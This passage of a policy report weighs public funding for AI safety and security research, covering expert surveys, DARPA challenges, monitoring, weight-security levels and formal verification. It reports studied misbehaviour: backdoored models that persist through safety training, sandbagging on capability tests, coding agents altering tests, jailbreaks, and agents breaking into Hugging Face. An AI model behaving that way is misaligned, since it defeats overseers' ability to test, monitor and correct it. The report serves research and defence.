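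The fourth result is that safety research should come early relative to customer use, because early knowledge protects against everything that follows. If customers give up 11.5% of their service and the extra safety research is spread evenly over time, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the company instead starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety and reduces that share later, the probability falls to 51%, which is a large improvement but still leaves catastrophe about as likely as not.

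The answer to who should give up computing power is sensitive to the break-even share. If that share rises above 95%, the computing power should come from capability research, even if customers could use everything it releases. If the share falls below what customers already get, the computing power should come from customers in either case.

| Change to the baseline | Break-even share | Cheaper source of computing power |
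| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.5% | Depends on what customers can use later |
| Capability research starts with 65% of computing power | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 46.6% | Customers |
| Research speed rises in proportion to computing power (ε = 1) | 41.1% | Customers |
| Extra service loses its value to customers much faster | 239.9% | Capability research |
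| Extra service keeps more of its value | 42.9% | Customers |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power | 116.0% | Capability research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |

Gan calculates that at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Above 64%, capability research is the cheaper source of funds for safety work in every case, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow that research to fund more safety work. But the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety research, so the share spent on capability research could be below 64%. An estimate for OpenAI in 2025 was about half, which is below the threshold.

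The model also leaves out much of the politics. It includes only one company and represents all its rivals with a 12-month limit on delay. It also assumes that a regulator can tell safety research from capability research, which companies may not do well. For example, Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety came from best-effort labels for a single week.

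Safety research that also advances capability complicates the rules further. Gan tests 13 versions of how safety research might work, and the regulator must choose fixed shares before knowing which is true. In the ten versions without this side effect, the chosen shares leave the probability of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of the best available choice. In the other three, the gap can reach 5.9 points in the main case. The side effect makes up for some of the delay, so a regulator who had known about it could have chosen more safety research.

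The model has no prices and doesn't include public grants. But a university's published findings would add to a company's safety knowledge without using the company's chips, much like the learning in the table that needs no dedicated computing power. The more a company can learn this way, the more it gains by slowing capability research while the knowledge accumulates. If safety research produces no knowledge, moving computing power into it from capability research would only prolong the danger. People who want to slow AI down therefore have a good reason to support public research too, at least if they think it will produce results.

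## Which safety problems private research leaves open

Companies pay for a lot of safety research because they have good reasons to stop their own products from misbehaving. They have much less reason to study failures that involve several companies' agents, to develop tests that outsiders can trust, or to prepare models for military use, so public money is most likely to add something there. The evidence for this is indirect, because companies don't publish what they spend on each research topic. It comes from a small survey of experts, a federal list of research problems, and what developers and outside testers have disclosed about current methods.

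### What 53 experts would fund

For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked researchers which technical work on AI reliability and security would do the most good. They listed 105 research areas and invited 515 people, many of whom had published papers in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 answered. Of those who described their jobs, about half worked at universities, most of the others worked at companies or nonprofits, and only one worked mainly for a government.

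Each person rated the areas they knew about for importance and tractability, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Importance meant that solving an area's main problems, and putting the solutions to use, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied each area's two average scores to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

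| Research area | Importance (people scoring) | Tractability (people scoring) | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Highest** | | | |
| Forecasting what larger models will be able to do | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
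| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| **Lowest** | | | |
| Control theory applied to AI safety | 3.09 (11) | 2.60 (10) | 8.04 |
| Model robustness and oracle protection | 3.00 (4) | 2.67 (3) | 8.00 |
| Why very large networks learn well (double descent) | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| Hidden biases of training procedures | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
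| The mathematics of optimization in training | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The experts preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. The Stanford optimizer project that UK AISI funded is the kind of research the experts ranked last. But a limit of two years and $10 million puts theory at a disadvantage, because theory seldom produces measurable results that quickly.

The order of the top few areas means very little. Three people scored the importance of the top-ranked area, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 2, its promise score would have dropped to 17, tying it for 14th place. The result for detecting hidden abilities is firmer. Sixteen people scored it, with averages of 4.38 and 4.25, and they agreed more closely than on any other area.

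The survey also has large gaps. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had too few scores, including everything on privacy, fairness, accountability and ethics. They also had to drop tests of whether AI can do AI research, which matter much more now than they did in early 2025. Respondents may have favored their own fields, and nobody can check this because the survey was anonymous.

Of the 15 areas that the survey lists as most promising, 13 averaged at least 4 on both scales. Giving each of them $10 million would cost $130 million over two years, or $65 million a year. That is less than half of the smallest sum in Kraprayoon's memo for the Federation of American Scientists. (Kraprayoon is also one of the survey's authors, so the two sources aren't independent.)

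Some important areas got low tractability scores because $10 million wouldn't achieve much in them. Understanding how language models reason scored 5 for importance and 3.5 for tractability, and finding ways to get a model to reveal what it knows scored 4.25 and 3.25. Most of the other areas with a large gap between the two scores concern computer security. O'Brien and colleagues think such problems need larger programs lasting several years, so a low tractability score can be a reason for government funding.

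The survey has a more basic limitation as a guide to government funding, because it asked whether extra money would help but not whether a company would provide it anyway. O'Brien and colleagues say that work on testing for dangerous abilities is underfunded relative to its importance, but note that frontier companies, METR, Apollo Research and two government institutes already do it. Five of the 31 respondents who favored this kind of work volunteered that a lack of money for top researchers was the main obstacle. That suggests a shortage, but five people is a small number, and researchers in most fields would say the same.

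### The 15 AI Forge challenges

In June 2026, DARPA, NSF and CAISI published the research challenges for AI Forge, the federal program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. They had discussed the challenges in January with eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies.

| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
| --- | --- | --- |
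| Find the internal causes of a model's behavior and use them to predict failures | Build models that recognize when they are unsure and ask for help | Make models resilient to poisoned training data |
| Trace failures that develop over many steps, without seeing inside the model | Track where every part of an AI system came from | Defend against attackers who keep probing and adapting |
| Automate explanations and check that they are true | Confine agents to sandboxes with verifiable limits | Keep a group of agents working after an attacker takes over some of them |
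| Explain an agent's plans and actions | Correct or pause an agent while it works | Protect models that keep learning after release |
| Check scientific results from AI that surpasses human experts | Design tests that predict performance in real use | Measure robustness well enough to support deployment decisions |

The second interpretability challenge concerns failures that appear long after their cause. Suppose an agent that orders spare parts for the Army misreads a unit's code in March and saves the mistake in its notes. In May, it sends helicopter parts to the wrong base. The Army can see what the agent read and did, but the developer won't let it examine the model. Investigators would first need a reliable record of every input, action and note. They could then restart the agent from different points, changing one thing at a time, and see whether it still sends the parts to the wrong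 base. This is slow because the agent may have taken thousands of steps, and each test would need repeating because the agent may behave differently on each run. DARPA wants tools that can do this and produce evidence good enough to assign responsibility.

The sandboxing challenge is to limit what an untrusted agent can do without making it useless. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a safety check takes five seconds, checking every action beforehand would add almost 14 hours of waiting. DARPA suggests making only high-stakes actions wait for approval, and reviewing the others afterward or by sampling. If 1% of actions had to wait, the delay would fall to about eight minutes. But the system would then depend on recognizing dangerous actions, some of which may look harmless.

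In its work on poisoned training data, DARPA assumes that nobody can fully check a dataset the size of the internet. A small number of planted files can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in certain circumstances. Researchers therefore try to limit how much any file can affect the result. One known method splits the data into 100 parts, trains a separate model on each and uses their most common answer. Ten bad files can corrupt at most ten of the models, so they can't overturn an answer that 70 of the 100 give. But each model learns from only a hundredth of the data, so it will be much weaker than one trained on all of it. Providing this guarantee for a frontier model is an unsolved problem.

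DARPA says industry neglects all 15 challenges because they have no immediate commercial payoff. That explanation is convincing for some of them. Few businesses need an agent that can work across several levels of classified information without leaking any, or a model that can keep learning from battlefield data while an enemy tries to corrupt it.

The argument for public funding is less convincing for other problems. Banks and hospitals also want agents that stay within their permissions, and a developer whose model has a backdoor has a defective product. The companies at the workshop would know which problems they weren't planning to work on, but they also gain if taxpayers fund research they need. DARPA hopes the program will reduce the risks enough for frontier companies to invest later, so it seems to expect that work on some of the challenges will eventually be profitable.

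Some parts of this agenda ranked higher than others in the survey. Validating and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th, and methods for controlling untrusted models 15th. But the study of a model's individual features and circuits ranked 60th, with some of the sharpest disagreement in the survey. Defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) ranked 51st, though only four people scored them.

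### What safety methods can do in 2026

Good behavior in testing doesn't show that a model has the right aims. CNAS describes an agent trained to collect a coin in an obstacle course. The coin was always at the far right during training, so learning to go right looked the same as learning to get the coin. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right.

Interpretability could help by showing which aim a model has learned, and it has had some success with narrower questions. In some tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. Researchers at Anthropic found parts of the model associated with this awareness. When they suppressed those parts, the model misbehaved more than the original test scores had shown.

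This was one question about one model, however. There is no agreed measure of how much of a model's behavior interpretability explains, but the share is probably small for a frontier model. According to DARPA, many methods show only that some internal feature accompanies a behavior, not that it causes the behavior. The methods also don't yet scale, because experts have to do much of the analysis by hand. Automating that work could produce fluent but wrong explanations.

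Training doesn't reliably remove bad behavior, either. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave when they saw a trigger. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behavior persisted after further safety training. Buyers may therefore need to know how a developer trained a model as well as how it performs.

Defenses against attack have improved but don't stop a determined attacker. In December 2025, the British government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that UK AISI's testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they needed to find a general jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. A few more hours probably wouldn't deter a foreign intelligence service, though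 they may deter a casual attacker.

If attackers can defeat a model's safeguards and training can leave hidden faults, developers have to watch what the model does, often with a second AI system that checks its actions and written reasoning. UK AISI says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well. In May, the institute drew on 25 expert interviews for a report on how oversight could deteriorate, which it introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

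By December, UK AISI had evidence from tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), states that alignment is not solved. It adds that one of the recent incidents in which agents misbehaved happened during the institute's own testing, which suggests that government testers can make mistakes too.

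Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how one developer combines such evidence. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did have harmful aims, though it is less confident of this for a pervasive misalignment. The argument needs several kinds of evidence because no single test is good enough.

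Anthropic lists weaknesses in its own case, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company thinks. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company also warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release. A low score could therefore mean either that the model is harmless or that it is hiding its abilities.

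In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited ability is the main reason for confidence, that confidence should shrink as models get stronger, unless safety methods improve too.

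The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication review. Even so, a veto gives a company more control over its critics than an outside reader would like. Anthropic has since promised evaluators more access, and METR expects different terms in future.

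### Sorting the problems by who pays

A problem can be unsolved without being neglected. Companies have put a lot of work into preventing jailbreaks, for example, and testers still find them. Without spending figures, the best guide to what companies will fund is who benefits from a solution.

| Who pays now | Examples | What remains for others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies, heavily | Following instructions, refusing dangerous requests, resisting jailbreaks | Mostly basic research with no quick use |
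| Companies, for their own products | Testing for dangerous abilities, monitoring agents, interpreting frontier models | Methods that work on any company's models and that outsiders can check |
| Almost no one | Failures among different companies' agents, alignment for military use, proof of how a developer trained a model | Most of the research |

The first group consists of problems that customers notice. A coding agent that changes the tests to make its work look successful annoys paying customers, and a chatbot that explains how to make nerve gas causes a scandal for the company that owns it. CNAS says that OpenAI and Anthropic released some models with serious cheating problems, then more capable models that misbehaved less. A federal grant for ordinary jailbreak defenses would probably replace some private spending.

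Companies may still spend too little on these problems. If a jailbreak helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would have no connection to the developer. A company could reasonably stop improving its defenses once customers and regulators were satisfied, even if spending another $10 million would prevent far more than $10 million in expected harm. The case for publicly funded work is therefore much stronger for preventing the most dangerous misuse than for making chatbots more polite.

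In the second group, companies do the research but have little reason to make it useful to anyone else. Anthropic's risk report covers Anthropic's models and depends on the company's own monitoring. OpenAI can build a monitor around the tools its own agents use. A hospital that runs agents from both companies needs a monitor that works for both, and someone other than the seller to evaluate it.

Developers also have mixed motives when they look for problems in their own models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company may benefit from understating what its model can do if more capable models face stricter rules. Tests for hidden abilities are therefore a good use of public money even though companies already run some, provided that the results are public and the tests work on several developers' models. Survey respondents added that monitoring research overlaps with surveillance, and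 suggested prioritizing work that would keep the monitoring outside direct government control.

The third group contains problems that arise between companies, with none clearly responsible, and problems that have a single unusual customer. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent, built by different developers, drive each other into a series of absurd orders. Each developer can say that its own agent worked as designed. In the survey, every area of research on interactions between agents ranked in the top 30. More than a year later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI now has a strong reason to study groups of its own agents, but nobody has as strong a reason to study how those agents behave with Google's.

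Private research leaves military alignment open because the government is nearly the only buyer of military AI. According to CNAS, research on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave has been limited. CNAS suggests building realistic test environments, like the simulated networks on which the armed forces already practice cyberattacks. It also wants exercises in which a red team plays a model that has turned against its operators, to see whether the safeguards would catch it.

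The last problem in the table follows from the experiment with hidden triggers. If testing a finished model can't rule out a backdoor, buyers will want evidence about its training. Cryptography could in principle let a developer prove that it trained a model on certain data without revealing the data. This would mostly benefit buyers, while the developer would have to do extra work and might disclose something awkward. CNAS recommends federal research on the technique.

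"Almost no one" is approximate and may soon be out of date. AI Forge covers several of these problems, and Britain's Alignment Project supports some related work. A bad enough incident can also move a problem into the second group quickly.

### A proposal for a different kind of AI

Most of the research described so far tries to make current models safer. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) doubts that this will be enough for uses in which a failure could kill someone. The report, written for the New Lines Institute, a foreign policy think tank, takes the minority position that the government should invest $1.5 billion over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks that learn from data with explicit rules or logic.

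A hospital could use such a system to set drug doses. A neural network would read the patient's weight from the notes and propose a dose, and an ordinary program would compare the dose with the maximum for that weight. The program would never approve a dose above that maximum, however badly the network failed, but this guarantee doesn't cover errors in the weight itself. If the network misread a child's weight as 70 kilograms instead of 17, the program would apply the wrong maximum and might approve a dangerous dose.

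Carchidi would spend $200 million in the first year and increase the amount annually. To total $1.5 billion over five years, spending would have to grow by about 20% a year, to roughly $420 million in the fifth. The average of $300 million a year is about 9% of what the government spent on non-defense AI research in fiscal 2025. He also wants NSF to create an institute for one application of neuro-symbolic AI, costing $80 million to $100 million over five years. NSF's AI institutes usually get about $20 million for that period.

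He admits that the approach may fail. He mainly argues that private investors are already betting enormous sums on one kind of AI, so the government should hedge. NSF supported John Hopfield's research in the 1980s, when neural networks were also a long shot, and Hopfield later shared a Nobel Prize for it. The comparison is fair but limited, because many other long shots from the 1980s led nowhere.

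Carchidi also cites an Arizona State University experiment that raises doubts about how far to trust models' written reasoning. Researchers trained three small models to find their way through a grid, using the steps of a path-finding program as examples of reasoning. The best-performing model had learned from steps the researchers had deliberately corrupted, so its "reasoning" evidently didn't need to make sense for its answers to be right. Written reasoning can still be useful in larger models. CNAS notes that frontier models sometimes write down an intention to deceive, and that monitors can catch it.

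His pessimism about current methods looks too strong for at least one use, driving. He points to Waymo's driverless cars, some of which froze in the street when San Francisco lost power in December 2025. But those cars rely heavily on machine learning, and they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, Fortune reported in November 2026.

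Private companies also fund some of the combination he wants. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, pairs a language model with a program that checks mathematical proofs. Mathematics suits this approach because a proof is either valid or not. A rule that an agent must never cheat would be much harder to write, because someone would first have to define cheating for every task the agent might get. Neuro-symbolic research therefore looks most useful for machines with a few clear limits, such as drug pumps and railway signals, and least useful for the general-purpose agents that worry most safety researchers. The proposed institute could test the idea on one machine with clear limits for less than a tenth of the full $1.5 billion.

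## Which security problems private research leaves open

Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief who copies its weights gets the result for almost nothing. AI companies therefore have a strong reason to keep out criminals and dishonest employees. They have less reason to pay for defenses that could stop the most capable foreign governments, because those cost far more and much of the benefit goes to the public. The argument for public money is strong for tamper-resistant hardware but weaker for formal verification, where companies have recently made fast progress with their own money.

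### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover of the building. It also defines a set of security levels, each based on the attackers that a system can probably stop. The levels don't cover jailbreaks, which misuse a model without copying it.

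| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login, ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | No copies of the weights on laptops, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them, two independent layers of security |
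| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | No network connection to the outside world except where customers need one, eight layers |

Each security level is defined by the attackers it must stop, so the measures it requires change as attackers improve. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* (New York Times, November 2026) that leading AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws very quickly. A criminal gang with such a system may be able to do what only a government could do in 2024. If so, the measures the table lists for SL3 may no longer be enough to reach it.

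RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest security levels but not about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

Companies don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk for FAR.AI, the researcher Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4.

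Like model weights, algorithmic insights (the research ideas that make models better) are worth stealing. A later RAND report defines five similar security levels for them. They are harder to protect than weights because an engineer can remember an idea without copying a file.

### Why SL5 needs the government

In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They think SL5 would take at least five years and active support from national security agencies.

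SL3 mostly requires companies to apply known methods thoroughly. They have to reduce the number of people who can access the weights, monitor those who still can, and assume that an attacker already has some access. SL4 is more expensive because companies can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware with their most important protections. They also have to accept slower, less convenient work. A rich company can still do all this by itself.

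SL5 requires equipment that doesn't exist yet, and RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". It also requires powers that companies lack. For example, a company can't run counterintelligence operations against a foreign spy agency or investigate its employees as thoroughly as the government investigates people who handle secrets.

Companies also have less financial reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), an essay for the Washington think tank IFP, gives the example of an enemy that plants a backdoor in a model to use in a war. The backdoor doesn't hurt the company's profits as long as there is peace.

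(Nevo also worked on the RAND report and on *AI Security Priorities*, so the three sources are not independent.)

Much of the government's contribution would be vetting, counterintelligence, guarded sites and realistic test attacks by intelligence agencies. These need public employees and legal authority, which a bigger budget for research grants wouldn't provide. Research on SL5 tools would give officials options. Nevo wants agencies to develop the tools now so that companies could adopt them quickly if a model became dangerous enough to need them. The full plan includes secure data centers costing tens of billions of dollars, but it starts with small pilots that run finished models rather than train new ones. While experts still disagree about whether SL5 would work, the pilots are much easier to justify than the data centers.

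Congress can also make companies pay for some of the protection. Section 1627 of the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2026 covered the security of AI that the Pentagon buys, including insider threats and supply chains. A version of it became section 1513 of the defense law that Trump signed in December 2025. The section requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for its AI contractors but provides no research money.

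As introduced in May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location before companies could export them. This would make smuggling harder, but it wouldn't stop someone from opening a chip to get at the model weights. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### What security experts would fund

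*AI Security Priorities* appeared in July 2026. Gekker and colleagues first interviewed five experts to collect ideas, then held a workshop for 14: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The 14 rated the importance of each proposed project from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to –10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so that a top rating counted for ten times as much as the next one down. Seven more experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing projects with the same aim. The study then calculated

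cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

The added 1 stands for the new project. If nine groups already work on a problem, the formula gives a tenth group one-tenth of the credit for solving it.

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage | An online hub for AI security resources |
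| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier test attacks |
| 3 | Permission systems for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Threat models for AI systems as attackers |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information about threats and incidents |
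| 7 | Ways to audit AI companies and systems | Technical security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for weights | Analysis of how AI hacking could affect society |
| 9 | Formal verification | Agreed definitions of key terms |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | Government-backed background checks |

Only two areas appear on both lists. The others differ because the formula favors areas that need little effort and have few existing projects. The experts rated the online hub about a fifth as important as confidential computing (8.75 against 42.73), but its cost-effectiveness score was more than 90 times as high. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives effort times the number of projects, which is about 4 for the hub and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing.

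The cost-effectiveness list is a poor guide to public spending on research because its formula multiplies two factors together: how difficult a problem is and how many companies already work on it. Confidential computing could score badly for either reason. Difficulty may be a reason for the government to help, but the presence of many companies is a reason to stay out.

The rankings are also sensitive to individual ratings. If one expert had rated formal verification 5 instead of 4, its average would have risen by at least six points, enough to move it from ninth place to fifth or higher. The published list of cost-effective areas leaves out auditing, which had the second-highest score, because auditing was already on the other list.

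Some of the study's authors have a financial interest in its recommendations. Three work for Irregular, a company that sells test attacks and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of them founded it and own shares. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents and could benefit from the recommendations on agents and formal verification. RAND told its peer reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias. The rankings are based on outside experts' ratings, which limits the problem, but the authors chose how to turn those ratings into scores.

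One of the choices, confidential computing, has some earlier support. The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step for protecting model weights.

### Confidential computing

Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and on its way between computers. To run a model, however, a server has to decrypt the weights, and anyone who controls the server's operating system can then copy them from memory. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running:

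1. The chip sets up a protected area that the operating system can't read.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software in that area and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer. This is called attestation.
3. The AI company checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are correct, it sends the protected area the key that unlocks the weights.
4. A customer's encrypted question goes in, the model answers it, and an encrypted answer comes out.

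If a dishonest engineer at the cloud company copied the server's memory, the copy would be unreadable.

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software has bugs. Attestation also depends on the part of the chip that checks everything else, called the root of trust. In December, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers had found a flaw in one such design, Caliptra, that could let the root of trust run unverified firmware. An attacker who exploited such a flaw might be able to make a compromised machine look genuine.

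Companies already have good reasons to pay for this technology. It protects the model's weights from the cloud company and also protects customers' data from the AI company, so banks and hospitals want it. Gekker and colleagues say Microsoft is working on it with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic.

The main gaps are in work that no single company controls. Chips from AMD and Nvidia have no common format for attestation, so an AI company that uses both has to check each in a different way. In its 2025 advice to the White House, IFP said the technology worked for a rack of Nvidia servers but wasn't yet robust enough for the large clusters that frontier models need. A federal laboratory could write a common format and test every manufacturer's chips against it. NIST already runs a similar testing program for cryptographic equipment.

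### Tamper-resistant hardware for weights

Confidential computing offers less protection against someone who can take the machine apart. A skilled attacker with physical access can probe a chip directly. Others can use a side-channel attack, working out the chip's secrets from its power use or the radio signals it gives off.

Gekker and colleagues propose protecting a model's weights with a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations, so the weights would never need to leave it. The AI company would load them once, into memory with no path to the outside. The device would accept questions and return answers, but would have no command for reading the weights. If sensors detected someone drilling into the case, the device would erase its keys.

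Banks already use sealed devices to protect cryptographic keys, but those devices hold tiny keys and do simple calculations. The module would have to contain something like a full AI chip, and Gekker and colleagues want it to run less than 10% slower than an ordinary chip. They cite estimates that it would take 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance that could withstand attacks by a state, and they think the whole module is probably several years from production.

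The device could also limit how fast data leaves it. If the weights take up two terabytes and the device releases at most 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who controlled the whole connection would need about 230 days to copy them. But a busier service would need a higher limit. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate users.

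Even with a perfect module in place, an attacker could copy a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Preventing this without making the answers less useful is an unsolved research problem.

The module is a good candidate for public funding because few customers need protection from the most capable states, and much of the benefit would go to national security. But it is also risky, because it would be designed for transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, and could become obsolete if companies switched to something else. A program could reduce this risk by starting with tamper-detecting cases, which would be useful with almost any chip. Nevo adds that the government has kept some of its own anti-tamper technology from companies. Releasing it, where that is safe, might achieve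 more than a new grant.

### Formal verification

Testing shows that a program works on the inputs someone tried, while formal verification proves something about every possible input. Suppose a program for opening pictures calculates how much memory to reserve by multiplying width by height. It stores the result as a 32-bit number, which goes back to zero after 4,294,967,295. A picture 65,536 pixels wide and high has one pixel more than that, so the program reserves no memory and then writes the picture over other data. An attacker may be able to use this to take over the computer. Tests that use only ordinary photos will not find the error.

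To rule it out, an engineer first writes a specification, such as "this program never writes outside the memory it has reserved". The engineer also needs a mathematical description of what each instruction does. The engineer then tries to prove that no input can make the program violate the specification. Here, the proof would fail at the multiplication until someone added a check that rejects oversized pictures. Finally, a small program called a proof checker checks every step of the proof.

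For AI security, Gekker and colleagues would like proofs that an agent can't send more than a set amount of data out of a network, or that programs sharing a computer can't read each other's data. The second proof would have to cover the software that keeps the programs apart.

Verification used to be too expensive for most software. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At $200,000 per person-year, the work would cost about $460 per line of code. Nevo notes that a leading AI company's software can run to billions of lines. At the same rate, verifying one billion lines would cost $460 billion.

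Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make verification much cheaper. An AI model's mistakes in a proof do little harm, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

### What private proofs leave for public money

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that many other programs use. RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language article *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes the method. Claude turned existing tests, which feed programs large numbers of inputs, into specifications. It then wrote about 180 million lines of proof covering 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the libraries. A separate tool, Rocq, checked the proofs.

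Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude fixed bugs and then proved properties of the corrected software.

The numbers make this achievement look more comparable to seL4 than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification, while the new proofs rule out particular failures under stated conditions. A library could give a wrong answer without crashing and still pass. The new proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, unlike the software that runs a data center, and only on one type of processor in a simulated version of Linux.

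According to Metz, several startups are trying to sell software verification, and OpenAI is working on it too. This is strong evidence that companies are not neglecting this research. In 2025, the Institute for Progress wanted the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation to launch a grand challenge for AI that verifies software. Today, much of the public money spent on such a challenge would probably replace private spending.

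Anthropic has also given some of its security research away. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software that proves which model produced a given answer. An outside tester could use it to check that a company's customers get the same model the tester examined. Anthropic built it with collaborators including MIT and published the code for anyone to use. But producing an answer with a proof takes about 72 times as much computing power as producing one without, so the software isn't ready for everyday use.

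One job left for public money is writing specifications, which define how software should behave. As Metz points out, someone has to write them before an AI system can prove that software meets them. An experiment that Help Net Security describes shows how much specifications matter. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic errors, in which software breaks a rule it should follow. When the model had to work out the rule itself and reason informally about whether the code obeyed it, it found eight of the errors. When researchers told it the rule, it found all 21.

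Newer models may need less help. In a related test using code review, Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 errors without knowing the rules, compared with 11 for Mythos 5. (Recent models remembered many of the older errors, so these scores may be too high.) But a model can't decide how much data a hospital's AI agent should be allowed to send outside the hospital. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* calls for more benchmarks for writing specifications and for tools that ordinary developers can use, both of which would be public goods.

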